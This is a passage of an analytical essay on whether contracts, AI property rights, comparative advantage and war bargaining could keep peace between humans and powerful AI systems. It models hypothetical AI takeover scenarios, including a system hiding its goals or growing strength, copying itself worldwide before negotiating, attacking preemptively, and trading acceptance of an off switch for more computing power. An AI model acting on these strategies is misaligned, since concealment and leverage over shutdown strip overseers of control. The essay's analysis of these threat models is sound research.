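Cooperation first becomes worth more than a lone attack at 1,667 trades, but a player would then need to be almost certain that the other side will cooperate too before choosing it. A player who thinks the other side equally likely to trade or attack should trade only if V is above 6,000. That requires 2,001 trades without discounting, or a d above 0.9995 with it.

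Above this point, trading is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player with no idea what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein claim that risk dominance favours cooperation in their model because cooperation yields so much more than conflict. This is true for large values of V, but when V is between 5,000 and 6,000, attacking is the less risky choice even though both sides would be better off trading.

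In Salib and Goldstein's three-round example, lasting trade is worth 12, a lone attack 10 and mutual attack 2, so a player should trade only if p is above one half. They describe cooperation there as the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but at that threshold neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A fourth round would make trade risk-dominant, because it would raise the value of lasting trade to 16 and lower the threshold to one quarter.

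Besides making contracts enforceable, granting AI systems rights would make them more confident that humans intend to trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could force such weak systems to work and keep all the gains, so sharing the gains would probably be a believable sign of good intentions. More powerful systems that arrived later could then look back on a record of humans keeping their contracts. Humans could likewise look back on the AI systems' record, although a weak system's good record may reveal little about what a strong one would do.

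### Would AI systems with rights obey the law?

The proposal has attracted interest from people who work on AI safety and from people who work on making AI more capable. *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025) introduces Salib as a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviews Assadi, who wrote the essay "The Case for AI Property Rights" and is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI training environments to leading AI developers.

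Some supporters of legal freedoms for AI argue that these freedoms would encourage honesty. A misaligned system that expects its owner to retrain it has a reason to hide its goals. If it could pursue them legally, it would have less reason to hide them. Consider a system of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could steal metal and risk deactivation, or it could earn money and buy the metal. If it had property rights, earning money would probably get it more paperclips. If the system turned out to be well aligned, people would lose little by granting it these rights, because it could give them what it earned.

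Critics reply that an AI system has a reason to deceive people whenever it wants something they don't want it to have. Property rights remove only one of many such cases. A system that can own a factory may gain more by also cheating its customers, evading taxes or secretly harming a competitor. Suppose a secret crime would double a system's wealth, including its expected future income, from 100 to 200, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it will get caught and lose everything. Committing the crime would raise its expected wealth to 0.6 × 200 = 120. The law deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 50 per cent.

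The two sides also disagree about why most people obey the law. Supporters think it is mostly because fraud and violence tend to fail where they are punished. Critics think that most people also want to fit in and seldom look seriously for ways to cheat, and that AI systems might lack this trait. The critics' point seems important because a legal system that works when one person in a hundred looks for loopholes might fail if every AI system did. But this is mainly an argument for better enforcement. It doesn't show that AI systems would behave better without rights, since a court can't take anything from a system that has no property.

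### Would humans honour the rights?

Even if AI systems kept their contracts, a legislature could later confiscate or tax away what they had earned. Most proposals would leave AI systems without a vote, so they couldn't prevent this politically. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants also lack some or all political rights, but few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because doing so would drive away the business that made their economic rights worthwhile.

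This reply is reasonable as long as the future gains from trade exceed what a government could seize. But AI savings could grow faster than those gains. At a discount factor of 0.9994, humans in the model value all future trade at 5,000. If the AIs saved the 3 points from every trade, they would own more than that after 1,667 trades, or about four and a half years of daily trading. From then on, humans would gain more by seizing the savings than by continuing to trade, provided the AIs couldn't fight back.

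AI systems could respond by spending what they earn or moving it out of the government's reach. They might also attack before the seizure. No legislature can fully rule out a seizure, because a later one can repeal its laws. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a promise that it will still have reason to keep later. Salib and Goldstein raise the same problem against a simple ban on harming AI systems. Trade reduces the problem, since humans lose something by breaking their word, but it can return as AI systems become rich.

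### Would rights make a later war worse?

AI systems could spend their earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. A moderately powerful system might keep the peace for years, grow rich through trade and then attack when humans could no longer resist. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger in this case. They reply that in their model war is practically certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it.

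This answer is weaker if war without rights is not certain. Suppose humans have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now and no chance of winning one later. If war is certain without rights, humans survive half the time, so granting AI systems rights improves humans' chances as long as the risk of the later war is below 50 per cent. But suppose war without rights is only 30 per cent likely, perhaps because AI systems are less able or less willing to fight than they are in the model. Humans then survive 85 per cent of the time if they don't grant rights, and granting rights helps only if the risk of the later war is below 15 per cent.

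To reduce that risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons and political influence. It could also require them to keep records of how they use their computing power. Ordinary damages wouldn't be enough, because an AI system that secretly increased its power might not yet have harmed anyone. The penalty should instead reflect how much closer the violation brought the system to being beyond anyone's control. Such penalties are possible only once AI systems have property and contracts to lose.

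Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems some rights that people have. A right to privacy would let the systems develop dangerous abilities in secret. A right to reproduce could let them quickly outnumber humans, since copying software is much easier than raising a child. They also warn that if an AI system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, the rights it does have might no longer give it any reason to keep the peace. Courts can discipline a single trader because they are stronger than it is, but they might not be stronger than a large alliance of AI systems, so closer cooperation among the systems could weaken the protection that courts give people.

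These duties would work best at the start, when AI systems are weak and have much to gain from legal trade, and worst against a system about to become too powerful to punish. Regulators would have to notice its growing power in time, and the system would have a strong incentive to hide it.

### What the argument needs from humans

If contracts did keep the peace, they would do more to support human survival than human control. AI systems that worked faster and saved more than people would come to own a growing share of the economy and gain much of the influence that wealth brings. People might still be richer than they are today, because even a small share of a far larger economy can be worth a lot. The rest of the living world would have less protection, because forests and wild animals can't make contracts. They would depend on people or AI systems being willing to pay to preserve them.

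Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails for an AI system so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human help. It also fails for less powerful systems if humans have nothing left to sell. People could trade away land, energy and computers for a while, but these trades would end once AI systems owned everything they wanted. After that, peace through trade would depend on whether AI systems still had a reason to pay for human work.

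## Trade and comparative advantage when one side is far more productive

The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Economists call this Ricardo's law, or the law of comparative advantage. It is the usual reply to the worry that people would have nothing left to sell to AI systems that can do every job better than they can.

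### What Ricardo's law proves

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates the law of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries, then argues that it gives humans little protection.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

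Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work (18 for hotdogs and 8 for buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 for hotdogs and 20 for buns). If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both are better off.

This works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, meaning that it gives up fewer buns for each one. Both countries benefit from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and in the example the price is 2.

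The same prices would work if Sylvanians took 1,000 times as long to make everything, because making a hotdog would still mean giving up 1.5 buns. But they would earn a thousandth as much. In the original example, a Sylvanian who works for ten hours makes ten hotdogs and can sell them for 20 buns, which is plenty if she needs 5 buns a day to live. At a thousandth of the speed, she earns 0.02 buns a day and starves, even though making hotdogs for Freedonia is still the best use of her time.

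The law of comparative advantage also assumes that both sides go on existing. As Yudkowsky points out, the law doesn't show that Europeans could gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. In his example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work in 26. If taking Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours, even after the losses from a war, Freedonia would do better to conquer Sylvania.

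### What it costs to keep a person alive

A person's upkeep cost is the value of the land, energy and materials they need to stay alive, measured by the best other use of those resources. Suppose an AI system could take these resources without a fight and cared only about what it could produce. It would gain by leaving the person alive only if

value of the person's output − cost of dealing with the person > upkeep cost.

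Human work is worth no more to an AI system than what the system would have to give up to get the same output another way. Using human work also means explaining it, waiting for it, checking it and correcting mistakes. This burden could outweigh the benefit of using people even if they stayed better at the work itself. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which humans keep an advantage in skill but AI systems become better at coordinating. Adding humans to a firm improves its skills but makes coordination harder, especially in a large firm. In one example, large AI firms undercut the firms that employ humans and drive them out of business, and human wages fall to whatever people could get without such a job.

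Keeping people alive may also be expensive. Suppose feeding one person takes 0.2 hectares of cropland, roughly the world average. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, that land receives 400 kilowatts. Solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would convert this to 80 kilowatts of electricity, or about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth about $35,000 a year before equipment costs. A person who worked 2,000 hours a year would have to produce more than $17.50 of value an hour, after subtracting the cost of dealing with them, to be worth more than the electricity.

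That figure changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Upkeep per year | Output needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | $35,000 | $17.50 |
| Panels are 40 per cent efficient | $70,000 | $35.00 |
| Electricity sells for $0.01 per kilowatt-hour | $7,000 | $3.50 |
| Panels cost $16,000 a year | $19,000 | $9.50 |
| Factories make a person's food from 1 kilowatt of electricity | $440 | $0.22 |

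The equipment cost assumes 400 kilowatts of peak capacity at $1 a watt, spread over 25 years without interest. The low electricity price may be more realistic than today's, because panels on 0.2 hectares for each of 8 billion people would generate well over a hundred times the world's current electricity output. The price would then fall sharply unless AI systems' demand for power grew enormously.

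The last row is low because farming wastes so much energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the field in this example turns 400 kilowatts of sunlight into 100 watts of food. A factory that turned electricity into food at 10 per cent efficiency would need only 1 kilowatt, or 25 square metres of panels. Housing and medicine would add to the $440. Such factories would make humans much cheaper to keep but would also remove a practical reason to maintain farmland and the living things it depends on.

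Even $440 could be too much. A machine that did the same job at the same speed on 1 kilowatt would use $100 of electricity a year, so the AI system would prefer it unless the hardware added more than $340 a year. But if the machine's chips could earn $20 an hour doing something else, using them for this job would cost $40,000 a year. A person whose upkeep cost $35,000 would then be worth hiring, provided dealing with them cost less than $5,000. Whether the person is worth hiring therefore depends more on what else the machine could be doing than on whether it does the job better.

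### Why a more capable AI might still hire people

The optimists base their case on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 by acting as a doctor for an hour or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, but only $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing. The more valuable the engineering becomes, the more the AI's owner loses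 by using it as a doctor, so a more productive AI can have more reason to delegate.

For trade to continue, AI systems must be short of something that people don't use. Smith thinks this is computing power, since human brains and muscles need no chips. Salib and Goldstein set two conditions. The resource that limits the AI must be one that human work uses little of, and the AI must always have another valuable use for more of it. An AI system whose goal is to discover prime numbers meets the second condition, because there are infinitely many primes. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to do jobs that would otherwise use computing time, such as maintaining its servers. If it is short of energy, it has an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

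Smith argues that the opportunity cost of computing power (the value of its best other use) would keep rising as AI made society richer, so no amount of computing power would make human work worthless. The argument is a reply to people who expect computing power to become extremely cheap.

This seems too strong for work in which quality matters. Suppose the patient in his example needs only one appointment, worth $1,000 with the AI or $200 with the human. At a price of $2,000, nobody would use the AI. If the price falls to $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human must charge less than $100 to compete. At $800, the patient does as well with the AI as with a human who works for free, so below that price the human can't earn anything. Smith's argument works better for jobs such as stacking shelves, where five slow workers can replace one fast machine, so each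 worker can always earn up to a fifth of what the machine costs.

Smith has some evidence that chips will remain scarce. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing power. But that trend comes from an industry that human engineers built. AI systems that could design and build their own factories might turn energy into chips much more easily, which would make energy the limit.

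When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed, and suggested laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such laws could protect people's living standards, but only if human governments are in charge. His argument also assumes that humans own the AI systems and receive their profits, and he lists as a separate worry that AI might demand to own its means of production. His argument gives an AI system outside human control a reason to hire people, but no reason to obey a limit on data centres.

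AI systems may also be slow to master some jobs. Salib and Goldstein mention work for which training data is scarce and delicate tasks that human hands do better than robots. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds checking AI systems' work and deciding what they should aim for, but calls this last human advantage "strictly provisional". These jobs are a good reason to expect a longer transition, but they would protect people permanently only if AI systems never learned to do them.

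### Horses and ants

Horses are the standard example of workers whose comparative advantage didn't save them. They could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but they needed stables on valuable city land and people's time to look after them. According to Smith, these costs mattered more than food, which was getting cheaper. Once the land and time had better uses, owners sent horses to slaughter. Europe now has about 90 per cent fewer horses than in 1890.

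People own nearly all of the world's land, whereas horses never owned their stables. A horse with secure property rights could have rented its stable to a garage and lived on the rent. Ownership helps, though, only if those with power respect property. Smith notes that markets can deprive poor people of necessities even without a war. Researchers think, for instance, that growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

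*We don't trade with ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) responds to the objection that AI systems won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and they might not remember an agreement. They could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects away from crops or looking for leaks inside walls. A colony of a million would eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to pay them. She estimates that they could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor for that, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. AI systems can talk to people, so the obstacle to trading with ants would not apply.

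Grace seems right that trade with ants would be useful if we could talk to them, and her example shows that a huge difference in power doesn't by itself rule out useful trade. But ants would be useful because they need very little food and can reach places that people can't. Humans might need many more resources and have no comparable skill. A superintelligence might also be able to build a cheap substitute for a human, whereas people can't build a cheap robot ant. Grace accepts that at some point people will be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. She also suggests that AI systems might learn to communicate with ants, and asks whether they would want to trade with ants for longer than with us.

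She also replies that a creature with no skills can still offer to get out of the way. We would happily leave honey in the garden if the ants in our kitchen would agree to move there. Humans could similarly offer not to resist in return for being left some land. This would spare the AI systems a fight, so the offer is worth something only while humans can still make trouble.

### Economic models of wages after AGI

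In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest that a model by Pascual Restrepo of Yale could be read as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality may be supplementary.

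In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because the amount of human work is fixed and any essential job done only by humans would hold back the whole economy. This differs from a simple reading of Ricardo, which might suggest that humans and AI would split the jobs between them. Restrepo notes that trade theory predicts that a very large country will make both goods itself and set their prices. A vast Freedonia would make both hotdogs and buns, and it would pay Sylvanians exactly what their work saved it, 0.6 of a Freedonian hour for each hour they worked.

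Human wages therefore settle at the value of the computing power that a person's work saves. Suppose AI needs 10 units of computing power to replace an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. The nurse then earns $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable.

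Labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and the long-run potential of computers at 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would then supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the world's computing power. Restrepo also disagrees with Smith about opportunity cost. In Restrepo's basic model, if computing power limits automation, the value of each unit of computing power falls during the transition and then levels off.

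In an extension of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, and the resulting technology keeps making computing power more productive. The equations then imply that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output. If computing power grows by 10 per cent a year and his measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find is 2, wages grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 15 per cent.

Restrepo also finds that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AGI and earn their old wages there. But he acknowledges that this argument fails if production also depends on scarce resources such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of both. This exception seems crucial to human survival, because food requires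 both land and energy.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts land at the centre of his argument, which he published with the research organisation Epoch AI. He uses a standard production function,

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. AGI counts as labour because it can replace any worker, and the amount of land is fixed. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall only by half, and technology that doubled productivity would cancel even that.

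Barnett thinks that faster innovation could well keep wages up for many years, but he is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the growing number of AGIs keeps pushing wages down. When there were only human workers, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to live, since starvation would reduce the number of workers. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of the energy an AI worker uses, which might be far less than a human needs.

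He estimates about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The model can't produce these figures, which are personal guesses that also allow for factors such as laws protecting human jobs. The long-run argument is stronger than the dates because it assumes only that technology reaches a limit, some essential resource stays scarce, and AI workers keep multiplying as long as they produce more than they cost.

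Wages could also rise in dollars and still fall short of upkeep. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) examines what happens when AI makes many goods very cheap but land and energy connections remain scarce. People who spend less on the cheap goods may use the savings to bid up the price of the scarce ones. The paper treats this as one possible result among several. If it happened, some people might be able to buy cheap software but still be unable to afford farmland.

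Other models suggest that the speed of automation matters. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) compares it with the speed at which the economy builds up capital. Suppose capital alone could sustain growth of 5 per cent a year and the model's measure of how easily one task can replace another is 0.5. Wages then grow by 4 per cent a year if automation proceeds at 2 per cent, but by only 2 per cent if it proceeds at 4 per cent. If automation exceeds 5 per cent, wages level off and labour's share of income falls to zero. In this model, a moderate pace is better for workers than a very slow or very fast one.

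*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero as AGI capital grows without limit. This seems inconsistent with the production function it uses. With ordinary parameter values, more capital raises the wage of a fixed number of workers or leaves it unchanged. Labour's share of income can still fall to zero, even if wages are high.

Evidence from past automation is more encouraging. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. They also find that labour's share is still above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so further automation should raise pay. But in their model wages fall if the share drops too far, and in the long-run AGI models it approaches zero.

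Forecasts for the next few years are also much milder than those from the long-run models. In the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, total output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 per cent lower and other wages grow faster. People could therefore have many years of rising or nearly stable pay before the long-run pressures became visible, if they ever did.

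People could survive low wages if they had other income. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity, though he doesn't rule out that they will lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution. Restrepo points out that people own land and other scarce resources besides their labour, and would receive the income from them.

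Suppose a woman's work is worth $5,000 a year to an AI system, which also rents land from her for $35,000 a year. She can live well on that income. But if the AI system seized the land, it would save $35,000 a year and lose at most $5,000 worth of work. Her work gives it little reason to keep paying the rent, so it will pay only if it cares about her or if taking the land would cost more than renting it.

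## Dividing territory and resources instead of fighting over them

War usually destroys some of what both sides want, so even a side that expects to win may do better by accepting a share without a fight. This is the idea behind the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell later developed. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the model to humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The model lets each side make offers as well as attack or ignore the other, which were the only options in the state-of-nature game.

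### The bargaining range

Suppose humans and an AI side both want the same stock of resources, which we can count as 1. War destroys a share d of it, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side wins with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from war and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer peace if humans receive a share between

(1 − p)(1 − d) and 1 − p(1 − d).

The divisions between these limits make up the bargaining range. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of everything. Each side expects 40 per cent from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives humans between 40 and 60 per cent. The range varies a great deal with the odds of winning and how much war destroys.

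| AI side's chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | Human shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.95% to 5.95% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | about 0.01% to 0.11% |

The width of the range always equals d, so an acceptable division exists even for a very weak side, as long as war destroys something. But the weak side's share shrinks towards zero as the strong side's victory becomes more certain and less destructive. The model also doesn't determine where in the range the sides will settle. If the AI side can make a final offer and refuse to negotiate, humans get the smallest share in the range.

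Whether people could live on 0.01 per cent depends on what the sides are dividing. If it is Earth's land, humans would get about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Northern Ireland. If all of that were farmland, it would feed about 7 million people at 0.2 hectares each. Nearly everyone alive today would die, though the species would survive. If the sides are dividing all the Sun's energy, 0.01 per cent would be more than 200,000 times the amount that reaches Earth.

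The model also assumes that neither side gains by attacking first. Suppose instead that whoever strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time, and war still destroys 20 per cent. Each side then expects 64 per cent from a surprise attack, and no division can give both of them that much. With this level of destruction, the range of acceptable divisions disappears once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5 per cent. The state-of-nature game has a similar problem, because a lone attack is worth 5,000 to either side and peace is worth only 6,000 to both together. The bargaining model therefore doesn't refute the prisoner's dilemma, but it shows how much the dilemma depends on the advantage of attacking alone.

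### Why a deal that both sides prefer may fail

Clifton's explanations for war between rational agents included private information and the inability to commit to peace. We can use the bargaining model to work out how serious each problem is.

Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of what two sides are fighting over, and each side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 48 per cent from war, so a deal is still just possible. If each thinks its chance is 70 per cent, each expects 56 per cent and no deal can satisfy both. The losses from war can offset only a little overconfidence.

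Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether it would win, and there has never been a war between humans and AI systems. Weapons that work on people may not work on software. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. Some human leaders might not believe that an AI system can fight at all, and would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. They would then refuse any deal that gave humans less than 80 per cent, even if each side really had a 50 per cent chance of winning.

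Talking might not settle the disagreement, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. They also find that a side's best strategy may involve a calculated risk of war, for example by seizing something first and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight over it. An AI system might do this by copying itself onto computers around the world before negotiations begin.

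Better tests of AI capabilities would reduce this danger, and so would research into how AI systems reach their decisions. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to privacy for AI systems partly for this reason. But openness helps only if there is a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. If both sides can see that a surprise attack would succeed, each has more reason to attack.

Some goods are also hard to divide. An off switch either works or doesn't, and one that worked half the time might satisfy neither side. The sides can often get around this by taking turns, drawing lots or offering compensation. An AI system could accept an off switch in return for a larger share of computing power. The harder problem is that an off switch changes who would win a later war. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever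 holds it. An AI system that accepted the switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it would have to trust humans to keep providing the compensation. Humans would face the same problem if they granted AI systems a right to improve themselves.

### When one side is about to become stronger

The most serious problem arises when the balance of power shifts. Suppose humans would win a war with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.1 from next year onwards, that war destroys 20 per cent of everything, and that humans have a yearly discount factor of 0.95. If controlling everything forever has a value of 1, this year accounts for 0.05 of it and all later years for 0.95.

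War now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to humans. If they keep the peace, the most the AI side can offer them this year is everything, which is worth 0.05. From next year it can take all but 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 without making war worthwhile for humans. If it does, peace is worth at most

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.126.

A rational human side therefore attacks first, even though both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

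War now is worth only 8 per cent to the AI side, so both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave humans between 72 and 92 per cent. But by next year the AI side could expect 72 per cent from war, and it would no longer have a reason to accept 28 per cent or less. The deal fails because the AI side can't commit in advance to keeping it.

The speed of the shift matters a great deal. In this example, humans do better to attack if they expect their chance of winning to fall below about 88 per cent next year. If it stays above that level, the AI side can make up for the loss with concessions this year. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which also suggests that rational agents may be able to bargain instead of fighting when the shift is gradual. He worries that AI progress could be sudden, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly and because AI systems may speed up AI research.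 He gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a strike meant to prevent a sudden shift.

A slow shift is safer, but it may leave humans with little in the end. The AI side could demand a slightly larger share each year, and humans would do better each time to give way than to fight, so they could lose control of nearly everything without any attack.

The example leaves out the value people place on avoiding war for its own sake. The gap between 0.72 and 0.126 is about 0.59, so humans would choose not to attack if they thought the deaths and suffering were as bad as losing more than 59 per cent of everything. Many people would probably think that of a war that killed billions, but few would think it of switching off some data centres, which is the more likely form of a human attack while AI systems are still weak.

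Unlike Sparta, which feared the growth of Athens, humans could prevent the shift in power by not building stronger AI systems. But a single company or country that stopped might fall behind its rivals. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this rivalry and argues that a state might attack another that was about to build a superintelligence. Shifting power could therefore start a war between humans before any AI system was strong enough to take part.

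An AI side that expected a preventive attack would have reasons to act early. But with only a 10 per cent chance of winning this year, it would gain little by fighting and would do much better to hide how strong it was about to become. Humans who knew this might distrust even a system that wasn't growing stronger.

### Do powerful agents usually leave others alone?

Some writers draw a more hopeful conclusion from biology, arguing that creatures with conflicting interests usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves hunt rodents there rather than the young monkeys. People could try to exterminate jellyfish but mostly swim away from them, and few people think about plankton. On this view, greater capability would make it easier for AI systems to destroy humans, but also to avoid them or work with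 them, so it gives no particular reason to expect that they would destroy humans.

The hawk-dove game, which biologists use to study fights between animals, helps explain why avoidance is so common. Two animals meet at a nesting site worth 10 points, and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the site or to lose 40 points from an injury, so its average payoff is (10 − 40)/2 = −15. If both yield, they share the site. The table lists the payoffs for the animal choosing the row.

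| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −15 | 10 |
| Yield | 0 | 5 |

An animal does best by fighting an opponent that yields and yielding to one that fights. In a large population, the two strategies do equally well when a quarter of the animals fight, and each animal then averages 3.75 points.

Animals do better if each one fights when it was there first and yields when it arrived second. None are injured, and an animal that is the owner half the time averages 5 points. No animal gains by breaking this rule when the others follow it, because one that always fought would average −2.5 points and one that always yielded would average 2.5. Respect for ownership can therefore last among purely selfish animals, without courts or promises.

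Male speckled wood butterflies seem to follow such a rule when they compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A study in the 1970s found that the male already in the patch won. But later experiments suggested that warmer males tend to win, and a male that has been sitting in the sun is warm, so intruders may give way partly because the resident is stronger.

This matters because the basic hawk-dove game assumes that the animals are evenly matched. If an intruder would win with probability w and suffer the injury otherwise, fighting an owner that is sure to resist is worth 10w − 40(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 80 per cent. An intruder that strong has no reason to respect the owner's claim. The owner can avoid injury by leaving, but only if it has somewhere to go. Jellyfish can live in parts of the sea that people don't want, but humans all live on one planet.

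Counting relations between species can also make coexistence look safer than it is. People ignore plankton because they seldom have anything to gain by harming it. Where people have wanted the same land as other large animals, the animals have mostly lost it. By one widely used estimate, wild mammals now make up only about 4 per cent of the weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Most of those losses happened because people had other uses for the land, not because they wanted to exterminate the animals.

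The claim that capability favours neither outcome also seems doubtful. If AI systems could easily either destroy humans or avoid them, they would choose according to what they gained from each option, and only destroying humans would free the resources that people use. The biological argument is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that have little use for what humans need than about systems that can always use more energy and materials.

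### When the stronger side expanded

European colonisation is a harder test, because both sides could talk, trade and sign treaties. In 1763, Britain forbade its American colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. The line was easy to recognise, but settlers crossed it, and the United States later expanded far beyond it. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and by 1877 the government had taken the land.

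Both agreements failed in ways the bargaining model would predict. The settlers' numbers and weapons were increasing, so terms that reflected the balance of power at the time of the agreement soon became outdated. The gold also made the land more valuable to the stronger side. AI systems might similarly find new uses for something they had agreed to leave to humans.

A boundary in Chile lasted much longer. An uprising by the Mapuche people that began in 1598 drove the Spanish out of most of their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain came to accept the river as a frontier and recognised Mapuche independence beyond it in 1641. Raids continued in both directions, but the Mapuche kept most of their territory for more than two centuries, while it remained hard to conquer. The Chilean army took it between 1861 and 1883, when modern rifles and the telegraph made conquest much easier.

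These cases don't prove that AI systems would expand onto human land. European settlers needed farmland and had few other places to find it, whereas machines might do as well in a desert or in orbit. Indigenous peoples also survived in most places, though often after terrible losses and with little control over their land. This history suggests that humans facing stronger AI systems would be more likely to lose control than to go extinct. But AI systems might have none of the colonisers' reasons for restraint. Colonisers often wanted native people as workers, allies or converts, and some objected to killing them.

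### What could hold a boundary between Earth and space

Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that any conflict would be about its borders rather than about everything. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that limits in war tend to hold at obvious places such as coastlines. An army that has promised to stay on its island can't cross the water a little at a time, so if it crosses at all, the other side knows the agreement is over.

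Such lines help when each side would limit a war if it trusted the other to do so. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war is worth 0.1. If only one side keeps to the limits, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Keeping to the limits is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. An obvious line can make each side more confident that the other will keep to the limits, because each knows exactly where the other expects it to stop.

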